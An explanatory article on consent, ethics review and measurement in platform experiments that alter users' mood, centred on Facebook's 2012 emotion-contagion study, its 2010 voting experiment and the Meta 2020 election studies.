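# Consent and oversight for AI systems that shift population mood

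## How mood is measured across a population, and when research rules apply

The largest social media feeds and chatbots each have hundreds of millions of users, and the company that runs one can change it for all of them at once. Some of these changes alter what people feel. Psychologists use "affect" for what a person feels at a given time, such as anger, sadness or calm, and "mood" for affect that lasts for hours or days. Companies and university researchers have run experiments on such changes to feeds and chatbots since at least 2012, some on people who agreed beforehand and some on people who did not know about the experiment. Any one person's feelings tend to shift only slightly. People still dispute whether a small shift across a very large population requires the consent and prior review that universities demand of psychological research, some other oversight, or none.

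### How feeds and chatbots affect feelings

A ranking algorithm is software that decides which posts a user sees and in what order, usually by predicting what the user will click, watch or answer. Some selection is unavoidable because a person's friends write more than that person could read. Ranking can change the emotional mix of a feed even when it isn't designed to. For example, if angry posts draw more replies than calm ones and engineers give predicted replies more weight, angry posts will move up the feed. A reader who sees more of them may become angrier through emotional contagion, the tendency of one person's expressed emotion to produce the same emotion in another. But a friend's cheerful holiday photographs may leave a reader envious or low, an effect psychologists call social comparison, so counting the happy and sad posts in a feed is not enough to determine how its readers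 feel.

Because a chatbot writes its own words, it affects users' feelings mainly through its tone, such as how warm, encouraging, blunt or flattering its replies are. Developers set that tone through training and through standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. One update can therefore change the tone of millions of private conversations on the same day. *Social Bots' Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies*, a study of automated accounts on Twitter, notes that researchers have found emotional contagion between people and machines as well as between people. But a bot's public post involves much less contact with a person than a long private exchange does, so findings about one apply only loosely to the other.

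Affect is easy to confuse with opinion and behaviour. An opinion is a view about something, such as a party or a policy. Behaviour is what people do, such as voting, posting or sharing. Platforms count some kinds of behaviour as engagement, including clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Time spent is an ambiguous sign of feeling, because people linger over things that delight them and things that upset them.

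A single experiment can change some of these outcomes and not others. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 consenting users of X. Users' warmth towards the opposing party changed, and the change was still present in a questionnaire the day after the experiment. The gap in warmth between one's own party and the other is called affective polarization, and it is an attitude towards a group, not a mood. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but not significantly in the later questionnaire. Reposts, likes and time on the site did not change significantly, so a company tracking only those measures would not have detected that some users had become angrier.

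### Three ways to measure affect

The cheapest way to measure mood across a population is to count emotion words. The usual tool is an emotion dictionary, which the World Happiness Report (2022) describes as a list of words that people associate with a particular emotion. Software compares each post with the list. In Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) used a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, and measured the outcome as the percentage of each person's words that were positive or negative. Researchers can analyze millions of posts this way without interrupting anyone or reading the posts.

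Counting emotion words also misclassifies some of them. The British Psychological Society gives the example of "pretty", which is in the positive dictionary but also appears in "it was pretty terrible". The count leaves out people who post nothing, and their mood may have changed most. A more basic problem is that people write for an audience. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) combined four studies in which young adults reported their feelings throughout the day, and compared the reports with the same people's Facebook posts. Feelings and emotion words did not predict each other. A statistical relationship did appear in simulations with increasingly large numbers of observations, but in three of the six models it ran in the wrong direction. Platform research usually relies on a huge sample to compensate for a noisy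 measure, but here a huge sample could make a misleading result look firm.

Kross and colleagues found that human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were consistently predicted how the writers felt, so the problem seems to lie in the word counts rather than in the text itself. The British Psychological Society, reporting on other null results, mentions a possible defence of word counts, which is that emotion words might reflect some part of emotion that people do not notice in themselves and so cannot report. Questionnaires alone cannot rule this out. Still, it is safest to read a change in emotion words as a change in how people wrote, and to require separate evidence before concluding that their feelings changed.

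An in-feed survey asks people directly how they feel, using a short question placed among the posts that they answer while scrolling. The version that Piccardi and colleagues built looked like an ordinary post on a yellow background. It asked users to rate how much they felt one negative emotion (angry or sad) and one positive emotion (excited or calm) on a slider from "none at all" to "extremely". The slider started empty and showed no number, to avoid anchoring the answer. The survey appeared in equivalent positions in the feeds the researchers had altered and in those they had not. After a user answered, the same type of question did not appear again for at least ten minutes. Participants answered an average of about 13 of these emotion surveys over ten days.

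This method records a feeling within moments of its likely cause, but it counts a flash of irritation the same as the start of a bad afternoon. People who close the app because it has upset them never reach the next question. A question about anger that arrives just after an angry post may also hint at the answer the researcher expects, although most participants in this study said afterwards that they had not noticed any effect of the software on their experience of X.

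The third measure is a questionnaire that people fill in later, away from the feed. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants before and after the experiment how often they had felt each of 15 emotions, on a scale from "never" to "all the time". These questions come closer to measuring mood, and to what a health authority would care about. But they rely on memory, and how people remember a week depends on work, family, illness and weather as well as the feed, so a real but brief effect can be lost in the average.

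Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in an in-feed survey but not in a later questionnaire, and they judge that their effects were probably short-lived. That is plausible, but participants rated the strength of a feeling on a 100-point slider in the feed, while the later questionnaire measured how often they had felt it, in only five steps. Some of the gap could come from the questionnaire being less sensitive.

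### What a small shift means for 100 million people

Because scales differ, researchers often convert results into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individuals' scores spread around the average. Researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the SD to get the effect size; Cohen's d, which many papers report, is one such measure. Suppose people with an altered feed average five points higher for anger on a 100-point slider than people with an ordinary feed. The effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD if the SD is 25 points, and 0.5 SD if it is 10 points.

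Effects in experiments on whole platforms can be far smaller than that. The largest in Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment was 0.02 SD, a difference no individual could notice. To see what such an effect could mean across a population, suppose that distress scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that distress begins at a fixed threshold, 1.5 SD above the initial average. Then 6.68% of people are above the threshold. If every person's score rises slightly, the whole curve shifts towards it.

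| Rise in everyone's score | Share above the line | People above it, per 100 million users | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.68% | 6.68 million | – |
| 0.02 SD | 6.94% | 6.94 million | about 260,000 |
| 0.06 SD | 7.49% | 7.49 million | about 810,000 |

The increase comes from people who were already just below the threshold. Around 1.5 SD, the curve contains roughly 13% of the population per SD, so a shift of 0.02 SD moves about 0.26% of people across the threshold. Those 260,000 people have each moved by the same 0.02 SD as everybody else, so none feels much worse, and the figure does not mean 260,000 new cases of illness. The count also depends heavily on where the threshold is set. At 2.5 SD, which would mark a much rarer and more severe state, the same shift adds about 36,000 people.

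The calculation assumes that everyone shifts equally, which is unlikely. The average would also be 0.02 SD if nine users in ten felt nothing and the tenth shifted by 0.2 SD. If those sensitive users were randomly distributed among the population, a similar number would cross the line, about 300,000, but each would have had a change ten times as large. If they were people already in distress, few would cross the line, and the harm would be that their distress got worse, which a count of crossings would not measure.

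It also assumes that the effect lasts. A feeling that fades within minutes does not leave anyone in lasting distress. But a company that adopts a new ranking applies it every time a user opens the app, so even a brief effect might recur many times a day, unless people get used to it. Week-long experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

The last assumption is that the measure tracks distress. The 2012 experiment found a 0.02 SD shift in emotion words, which, given the findings of Kross and colleagues, can't simply be read as an equal shift in feeling. The table is best read as showing how large the problem would be if actual, lasting distress shifted by that amount.

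The size of an effect also limits who can detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 SD at the usual level of statistical significance, an experimenter needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups. A difference of 0.06 SD requires about 4,400 people per group, which a university team that recruits and pays volunteers can sometimes manage. Platforms routinely run experiments of the larger size, but nearly no one else can, so outsiders will usually depend on the company to learn that an effect as small as 0.02 SD exists.

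### Informed consent, review boards and the Common Rule

Platforms detect effects on mood with A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups' averages that is too large to be chance must come from the product. Clinical trials use the same design, but the law treats the two very differently.

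A clinical trial needs informed consent, which means agreement given beforehand by someone who knows what the study involves and may refuse. The main American rules on consent are in the Common Rule, a federal regulation on research with human subjects. It is called "common" because many agencies share it. The health department (HHS) and fifteen other federal departments and agencies issued the current version, according to Columbia University's *Human Subjects Research Regulations*. Under the text in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an investigator must explain the research's purpose, expected length, procedures and foreseeable risks, and must tell people that they may refuse, or stop at any time, without penalty. The investigator must also provide the information a reasonable person would want before deciding. Terms of service fall well short of this standard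 when they do not describe the experiment and the user accepted them on opening an account, perhaps years earlier.

The regulation also requires an institutional review board (IRB) to approve research on people before it starts. In much of Europe, an ethics committee does this. An American board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board decides whether the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the knowledge to be gained. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and it can withdraw approval later, for example after unexpected serious harm to participants. In some low-risk studies, it may waive consent.

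These rules apply only if the activity is "research", which the regulation limits to systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition of a human subject includes a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through an intervention, such as a manipulation of the person's environment "performed for research purposes". Reordering someone's feed to learn how emotions spread easily fits both definitions. Reordering it to find out which version of an app keeps more customers arguably does not, because the aim is a decision about one product. A 2014 commentary on the medical site KevinMD applied this reading to Google's 41 experiments to find which shade of blue drew the most clicks on advertisements. It added that Facebook's 2012 experiment became controversial because the company had tried to answer a general scientific question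 and then published the answer.

The legal definition of research depends on what a study is designed to do, not on whether it is published. If a company designed a study of human emotion in general and never published the results, the study would still count as research. The company could usually run it without a board, though, because the regulation covers only research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Most universities apply it to all their studies of people, however they are funded, as *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects* explains. Work done outside a university needs no board if it has no federal money and is unconnected to products such as drugs, which have their own federal rules. Verma (2014), the editor of the journal that published the 2012 experiment, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private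 company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, even though the journal's own policy was to adhere to it.

A large volume of testing falls outside research rules. *The Upworthy Research Archive* contains 32,487 experiments from a single American media company, Upworthy. Headline writers need no committee's approval to run such tests. When academics later collected the results for study, Cornell University's review board decided that US research ethics regulations did not govern that project either, because Upworthy had run the tests alone, years earlier, and the data described no individuals.

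### The same change as a study and as a product release

Whether the Common Rule applies depends on the purpose of the work and the institution doing it, not on how many people are affected or how large the effect is. A psychologist at a typical American university who wants to test a ranking change that shows 500 volunteers more sad posts must write a protocol, submit it to an institutional review board and, unless the board waives the requirement, obtain each person's consent. A company that tests the same change on five million users to see whether they stay longer needs neither approval nor consent under the Common Rule, either for the test or for releasing the change to everyone.

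One reason for drawing the line there is that shops, newspapers and broadcasters alter people's moods all the time, and requiring consent for every new headline or shop window would be unworkable. Another is that researchers have a particular conflict of interest, which is partly why their work gets independent review: they want results and may overlook what their methods do to the people they study. But a company that wants more engagement has a conflict at least as strong. KevinMD complained that the line creates "weird disincentives", because firms that ask a scientific question in public invite demands for consent and review that they could avoid by running the same test and saying nothing. A test is also not obviously worse for users than an untested release, since an A/B test on 1% of users exposes fewer people to a bad change and someone measures the result.

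Extending the Common Rule to companies would close only part of this gap. A review board weighs a study's risks to its participants, and HHS tells boards to set aside the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. A board could therefore properly approve a week-long test of sadder feeds on a few thousand people because the risk to each was small, without considering what would happen if the company then gave the sadder feed to 100 million people.

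State law can go further than the federal Common Rule, which leaves stricter state protections in place. According to MediaPost, the law professors Grimmelmann and Henry wrote to Maryland's attorney general asking for action against Facebook and the dating site OkCupid over experiments on their users. They argued that a 2002 Maryland law requires informed consent from research subjects, even when a private company runs the research and the Common Rule does not bind it. Under that law, they said, both firms had to describe their experiments, disclose the risks and let people opt out. They wanted a court order against any further experiments without consent.

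## Facebook's experiments on voting and emotion, 2010 and 2012

The Facebook experiment behind the letter to Maryland's attorney general concerned emotion and ran for one week in January 2012. Fourteen months earlier, the company had tested whether a message in the feed could get people to vote. The voting experiment is easier to interpret because voting, unlike mood, leaves a public record. It also gives a sense of how a very small effect can add up when tens of millions of people receive a message.

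### The voting message of 2010

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook randomly sorted the American adults who opened the site into three groups. About 60 million people saw a box at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote. The box had a link to local polling places, a count of users who had reported voting, an "I Voted" button, and pictures of up to six friends who had pressed it. Another 611,000 people saw the box without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no box. Bond, Fariss and colleagues then matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records (*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, 2012).

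Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw no box. The box without faces made no difference to turnout. Faces raised the share of people who pressed "I Voted" from 17.96% to 20.04%. That rise is about five times the rise in recorded votes, so a company that counted only clicks would have overestimated its effect on turnout.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, explain that the voting records came from states with about 40% of the country's registered voters. To convert the 0.39 points into votes nationwide, the researchers took 0.39% of the roughly 6.2 million matched people who had seen the faces and divided by 0.4, which gives about 60,000 extra votes. The published standard error of 0.17 points gives a wide plausible range, from under 10,000 votes to about 110,000.

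Most of the headline figure comes from a second estimate, of people who voted because a close friend had seen the box. Bond and colleagues counted two users as close friends if they interacted more than about 80% of Facebook friends did, which gave the average user about ten. Each close friend who saw the faces raised a user's own chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. This is only slightly outside the range expected by chance: when the researchers shuffled the groups at random, 95% of the values fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points. The estimate implies about 280,000 further votes, for a total of 340,000, or 0.14% of the voting-age population. Bond and colleagues note that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

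The team repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election with 15 million matched users. The raw difference in turnout was 0.17 points, which was compatible with no effect. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with a range of 0.03 to 0.44. Jones and colleagues estimated that the box produced 90,000 additional votes directly and 180,000 through friends. It is fairly safe to believe that the box raised turnout, since both experiments point the same way, but the estimate of additional votes is rough.

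Everyone who saw the box could tell that Facebook was encouraging them to vote, but they took part in the experiment "unwittingly", according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook shows how ads and friends affect our*. In *All the world's a laboratory?*, Puschmann and Bozdag cite law professor Jonathan Zittrain's warning that a company able to persuade people to vote could also persuade them to vote for a certain candidate. The experiment did not test that kind of persuasion, but it suggests a simpler method. A company might tip a close election, without changing anyone's opinion, by showing the box mainly to one party's supporters.

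### A week of filtered feeds

Between 11 and 18 January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, ran the experiment. He published it in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had both been at Cornell University at the time. The voting experiment had included only adults. The paper on the emotion experiment names only one condition for inclusion, which was viewing Facebook in English. It mentions no minimum age and no attempt to exclude people with depression.

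Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from an emotion dictionary's positive list, and negative if it contained at least one from the negative list. It labelled 46.8% of posts positive and 22.4% negative. Facebook then ran two experiments in parallel, hiding some positive posts in one and some negative posts in the other. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a chance of being hidden. That chance was fixed for each user at between 10% and 90%, based on their ID number. A hidden post could appear the next time the feed loaded, and users could still find it on the friend's own page. The experiments did not affect private messages.

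Hiding posts changes a feed whatever their tone, so each experiment needed its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. Because 46.8% of posts were positive, the control for a user who lost 10% of positive posts was a user who lost 4.68% of all posts. In the experiment that hid negative posts, the equivalent figure was 2.24%. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once that week, or about 620,000 in all. Nearly 70,000 others apparently wrote nothing, so the experiment has no outcome data for them.

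Kramer and colleagues first checked that the groups' percentages of positive and negative words had not differed in the week before. They then compared each filtered group with its control, giving more weight to people with higher omission rates. The people who posted wrote about 122 million words, or roughly 197 each, so the percentages can be converted to word counts.

| Posts hidden | Words counted | Change in share of words | Approximate change over the week | Printed d | d recomputed from t |
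|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 points | one fewer per 5 people | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 points | one more per 13 people | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 points | one fewer per 7 people | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 points | one more per 8 or 9 people | 0.008 | 0.008 |

People who saw fewer positive posts in their feeds wrote slightly less positively and slightly more negatively, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest change was one fewer positive word for every five people over a week.

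The change in how much people wrote was bigger. Users shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls, or six to seven words each, and users shown fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. These sizes deserve some caution because the printed test statistics show a stronger result for the smaller fall. In *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*, Meyer (2014) drew the commercial lesson that people type less when their feeds are blander. A company that ranked posts for engagement alone would have a reason to keep emotional posts in the feed, regardless of their effect on readers' moods.

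### A misprinted effect size

The paper's much-quoted effect size of 0.001 is probably a misprint. It describes the rise in negative words when Facebook hid positive posts. For two groups of equal size, Cohen's d is approximately 2t ÷ √df, where t is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and df, the degrees of freedom, is close to the number of people compared, about 310,000 in each experiment. This formula reproduces the paper's other three effect sizes. For the rise in negative words, t is 2.71, so the formula gives 2 × 2.71 ÷ 557, or about 0.01, ten times the printed figure.

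A second check leads to the same conclusion. A change of 0.04 percentage points would equal 0.001 SD only if the SD were 40 points, but the other experiment's result for negative words implies an SD of about 3.5 points.

Kramer and colleagues used the effect size of 0.001 to argue that scale matters. They wrote that an effect of that size would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotion expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. The correction doesn't change that estimate, which depends on the 0.04-point difference, and the effect is still tiny. But anyone who cites 0.001 standard deviations as the size of emotional contagion on Facebook is probably repeating a misplaced decimal point.

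One of the printed significance levels looks wrong too. For the rise in positive words after negative posts were removed, the printed values are t = 2.19 and P < 0.003, but that t value corresponds to a P value of about 0.03. A P value of 0.03 is weak evidence on its own, particularly when it comes from one of four tests.

### Whether the words reflected feelings

Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions on Facebook "influence our own moods". They inferred this from measurements of wording, but the dictionary and the design of the filter both weaken that inference.

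Panger, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, argued in a 2016 article that the filter both removed positive posts and raised the share of negative ones. If 46.8% of the posts in a feed are positive and 22.4% are negative, removing half the positive posts leaves 76.6 of every 100 posts and raises the negative share to 29%. (This assumes that no post was both positive and negative; Kramer told Panger that he did not know how many were.) A control feed that loses the same number of posts at random keeps its original mix. Users in the filtered group may therefore have written more negatively because they saw less good news from friends, or because bad news made up more of their feed.

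Earlier research had suggested that other people's happy posts make readers envious. Kramer and colleagues presented their result as evidence against this, since people who saw fewer happy posts became less positive. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, later wrote that the company's own research showed people responding positively to friends' positive posts. But envy could have gone undetected. A reader with more happy posts in the feed also has proportionally fewer sad ones, and the second change could cancel the effect of the first. People who envy their friends are also unlikely to post about it where those friends will read it.

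The mix of posts also weakens the paper's case against mimicry. Kramer and colleagues argued that copying friends' language could not fully explain the results, because hiding negative posts made people write more positive words as well as fewer negative ones. But if hiding negative posts raises the share of positive ones, copying would produce both changes. The increase in positive words is also the result with the weak P value.

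The paper says that word counts based on the dictionary correlate with self-reported and physiological measures of well-being, and cites three studies. Panger (2017), in *Emotion in Social Media*, checked the studies and found little support for the claim in any of them. In one, a group chat experiment with Guillory as first author, the word counts did not distinguish people conveying negative emotion from people conveying none.

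Panger then tested the dictionary himself. For a week, 344 Facebook users reported their feelings at intervals during the day, and at the end they rated the emotion in their own recent posts. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with the feelings they had reported, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For word counts from the same posts, the correlation was 0.09, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. It was so low because the typical post was eight words long and usually only one word matched the dictionary. Panger used a later version of the software than Facebook had. His result agrees with that of Kross and colleagues.

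The weak correlation between word counts and mood doesn't by itself invalidate the experiment. Random error in an outcome largely averages out across 155,000 people per group, and Facebook assigned the groups at random, so the filter did change how people wrote, but it's unclear how. If it worked only by changing people's moods, and word counts follow mood as loosely as they did in Panger's sample, a shift of 0.02 SD in words would require a shift in mood of about 0.02 ÷ 0.09, or 0.22 SD. That would be a surprisingly large effect for a week of missing posts.

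People may instead have changed what they wrote without feeling any different. *In defense of Facebook* (Yarkoni, 2014), a psychologist's blog post, gives the example of someone who logs on to announce a wonderful day at the beach, sees that an acquaintance's father has just died, and decides not to post. The news may not have saddened this person at all; it just seemed a bad moment to celebrate. The whole effect amounts to one word per five people, so a fairly small number of such decisions would produce it. This seems the likelier explanation for most of the change, though the experiment can't rule out a real shift in mood that was much smaller than 0.22 SD, or one concentrated in a few people.

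Panger's reports from daily life offer little support for contagion either. Facebook posts were more cheerful on average than the lives of the people who wrote them, so contagion should have made people more cheerful while browsing. But people felt slightly less positive while browsing Facebook than at other times, by about 0.1 SD, and they were also sleepier and more bored. The data are observational, and bored people may simply open Facebook more often.

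### Emotion spread by rain

*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), a study from the same period, used rainfall to test for contagion without altering anyone's feed. Friends often have similar moods because they choose each other or share experiences, which makes influence hard to isolate. Rain is an external cause of changes in the mood of a city's posts. If the mood of posts also changes in a dry city where many people from the rainy city have friends, influence between friends is a plausible reason.

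The team, which included Kramer, analyzed posts by English-speaking users in the 100 largest US cities over 1,180 days between 2009 and 2012. A rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19% and increased negative posts by 1.16%. For each additional positive post a person wrote, their friends in dry cities together wrote 1.75 more positive posts, and for each additional negative post, those friends wrote 1.29 more negative ones. A rainy day in New York produced an estimated 1,500 extra negative posts in the city and about 700 elsewhere.

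Those multipliers add up the responses of all a person's friends, which makes them look far larger than the effects in the feed experiment. Users in the 2010 voting study had 149 friends on average, so 1.75 posts comes to about 0.01 of a post per friend. Positive words made up 3.6% of everything people wrote in the 2012 experiment, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points is a relative fall of nearly 3%. The filter's effect on emotional writing seems to be in the same range as the direct effect of a rainy day, though the rain study counted posts rather than words.

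Two checks support the rain study. The next day's weather did not predict friends' posts, and the result held after the researchers accounted for posts about the weather. But the method depends on rain affecting friends elsewhere only through posts, and people in rainy cities also phone and text their friends. It also relies on the same emotion dictionary. Ferrara and Yang (2015) also avoided altering feeds in their Twitter study, *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, because of the ethical objections to Facebook's experiment. They compared what users had seen with a statistical model of what they would have seen without contagion. Because this comparison has neither random assignment nor a substitute such as rain, it leaves more room for other explanations.

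### Who consented and who reviewed the emotion experiment

Facebook told none of the 689,003 people beforehand that it would filter their feeds, and the paper mentions no explanation to them afterwards. Kramer and colleagues wrote that everyone accepts Facebook's Data Use Policy before opening an account, and that this constituted informed consent. Goel (2014), in *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry*, reported that Facebook also argued that its 1.28 billion monthly users had given blanket consent to research as a condition of using the service.

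The policy in force during the experiment, in January 2012, did not mention research, which weakens that argument. Facebook added the word "research" in May 2012, according to a Forbes report that Meyer cites. Even with that word, a general clause falls short of informed consent because it does not describe the experiment.

Cornell's review board did not assess the experiment either. It decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The university said that Hancock had worked only on the results, after the experiment ended, and so had not directly engaged in research on people. But the paper's note on contributions lists all three authors as having designed the research. The board's reasoning holds if the two Cornell researchers planned only the later analysis, but loses its main premise if they helped to plan the filtering.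 The public statements do not show which they did.

Federal funding would probably have brought the 2012 emotion experiment under the Common Rule. Cornell listed the Army Research Office as a funder in its first announcement, but later corrected the announcement to say that the work had no external funding.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) could still have objected. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper, told The Atlantic that she had been concerned until the authors said their local board had approved the work. She later explained that their letter had described Cornell's approval of a "pre-existing dataset". Fiske had therefore relied on a board that never weighed the risks to users. The board had stepped aside because Facebook had already finished the experiment. Fiske called the ethics an open question and said she was "a little creeped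 out".

In July 2014 PNAS published an Editorial Expression of Concern, a formal notice that warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Verma wrote that informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most instances under the Common Rule, and that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with those practices. He defended the decision to publish on the grounds that the rule did not bar the authors from using data a private company had collected. The notice did not question the paper's findings.

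University review was possible for research of this kind. The review board of the University of California, San Diego, approved the rain study, which Kramer also co-wrote, and waived consent for it. The same board approved the 2012 voting experiment, which, unlike the rain study, altered what people saw. It might well have waived consent for the emotion experiment too, but it could also have asked for a minimum age or a notice to users when the week ended.

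Kramer apologized in a public Facebook post on 29 June 2014 for the way the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused. He said the team had never meant to upset anyone, and that users had written on average one fewer emotional word per thousand. He explained that the team had wanted to examine the worry that friends' happy posts leave people feeling bad, a question about well-being that an outside scientist might also ask. He said the team had also been concerned that friends' negativity might keep people away from Facebook, which is a commercial concern. In hindsight, he wrote, the benefits of the paper "may not have justified all of this anxiety".

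### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 3 July 2014. EPIC alleged that Facebook had not told users it would share their personal information with researchers (Kopytoff, 2014, *Privacy group files F.T.C. complaint against Facebook over study*). It argued that this was a deceptive trade practice and breached an existing settlement that put Facebook's handling of privacy under FTC supervision for 20 years. It also asked the commission to make Facebook publish the News Feed algorithm.

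EPIC's complaint said Facebook "purposefully messed with people's minds", but its legal case depended on what Facebook had told users about their data. If Facebook had described its data sharing accurately, it could have run the same experiment and left EPIC with much weaker grounds for this complaint.

That autumn, according to EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission FTC in re Facebook* (2014), Facebook announced revised guidelines on the user data it discloses to researchers. The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action over the emotion experiment. EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order* states that the commission first fined Facebook in July 2019, after failing for years to act on complaints.

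### The argument that such changes are routine

Yarkoni defended the experiment partly because its effect was small, comparing it to making American men a twentieth of an inch taller. He also pointed out that Facebook had only removed posts and had added nothing designed to upset anyone. He argued that there was no natural feed to disturb, since Facebook already filtered what people saw. Goel reported that about 1,500 items were available when a typical user logged in at the time, and Facebook showed about 300 of them. In Yarkoni's view, a company that constantly changes feeds to earn more money does nothing worse when it changes them for a week to answer a scientific question and publishes the answer.

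Facebook had done this before, on a larger scale. Puschmann and Bozdag describe a study, published in 2012, in which Facebook's researchers randomly blocked some posts from the feeds of a pool of about 250 million users to learn how information spreads. The study caused no comparable outcry, but Puschmann and Bozdag do not accept that a practice is acceptable because it is common. They call persuasion manipulative when people have not volunteered for it and do not know what the persuader intends, and they expect most users to care more about the secrecy than about the size of the effect. They also list conditions that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel has proposed for experiments on society, including informed consent, approval by a democratically legitimate body, protection for vulnerable people, and some power for the subjects to stop the experiment. Facebook's emotion experiment met none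 of these four conditions.

In the comments under Yarkoni's post, a reader objected that nobody could have known beforehand that the effect would be tiny, and asked what the filter might do to someone contemplating suicide. Yarkoni answered that no study could meet that standard, since researchers never know their results in advance. He said review boards compare a study's risks with those of ordinary life, and an ordinary Facebook feed already carries news of deaths and cancer diagnoses. He had obtained waivers of consent for online studies at three institutions on that basis, and he agreed that Facebook could reasonably seek a waiver when it planned to publish.

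His comparison works well for an average user over one week, but less well as a reason to skip review. Someone outside the project decides whether to grant a waiver after looking at the plan, and no outsider looked at this plan before the experiment ran. Facebook told reporters that it had a strong internal review process. Kramer said the process had "come a long way" since 2012, which suggests it was weaker when he ran the experiment.

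Yarkoni also predicted that the outcry would stop Facebook from publishing its experiments but not from running them. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* reports that a group of ethicists similarly warned of a chilling effect on research. The prediction is difficult to check because outsiders can't easily see experiments that Facebook doesn't publish. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, says the criticism may have driven such experiments "into the shadows", and that the debate may also have helped bring about Facebook's later ethical review process.

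## The 2020 US election studies: leaving Facebook and Instagram, and changing their feeds

Eight years after the emotion experiment, Facebook again altered what some users saw and let researchers publish the results, but this time it asked the users first. The company, now called Meta, worked with outside academics on a set of studies around the 2020 presidential election. Most of the studies measured political opinions, but one, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), measured mood. The researchers paid about 35,000 people to leave Facebook or Instagram for a while and asked how they had felt. It is the largest experiment of its kind. The paper was published in a journal six years after the election, following an April 2025 working paper with the same main estimates.

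### Who designed, ran and paid for the studies

Meta paid all the costs of the studies but did not pay the academics. When Facebook (2020) announced the project, it promised not to restrict the researchers' questions or conclusions, and said it could review their papers before publication but not reject them. Professors Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and picked 15 colleagues, whom Meta could not veto.

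Allcott and colleagues describe in an appendix who did what. Academics and Meta staff designed the studies together. Meta recruited most of the participants, changed their feeds or switched off their accounts, and collected the data on what they did on the platforms. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, won the contract to run the questionnaires. Meta staff did most of the first analyses. The academics checked the code, looked at results over shared screens and, where possible, reran the analyses on anonymized data inside Meta's system.

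The team preregistered each study by filing its hypotheses, outcomes and statistical methods before it had the results. This prevents researchers from measuring dozens of things and reporting only the favorable results. Each paper's "core authors", all academics, had the final say on the plan, the analysis and the text. Meta could ask for changes only to protect confidential or personal information, and it asked for none in the paper on mood.

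These guarantees covered how the team answered its questions but not how it chose them. The project's four areas were misinformation and knowledge, polarization, political participation, and attitudes to democracy. None of them included mood, though the plan for the deactivation study, in which people stopped using a service, listed it as a secondary outcome among 61 primary and secondary outcomes.

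### What participants agreed to

Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds. The consent form for the deactivation study said how much participants would earn and that they would have to leave the platform for one to six weeks. It also said the researchers would link participants' answers to their activity on Facebook and Instagram and to public records, such as whether they had voted. It described the risks as no greater than those of everyday life and said people could stop at any time.

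Consent to a feed experiment has to be vaguer, because people may react to knowing exactly how their feed has changed. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues got consent to the study from 23,377 participants without telling them which group they were in. For three months, Facebook showed half of them about a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The team chose to reduce such content rather than add more, partly for ethical reasons. It also planned to end the intervention before the election if measures of participants' welfare changed much more than expected, a stopping rule modelled on clinical trials. Facebook could have asked for the same kind of consent in 2012 without revealing which posts it was hiding.

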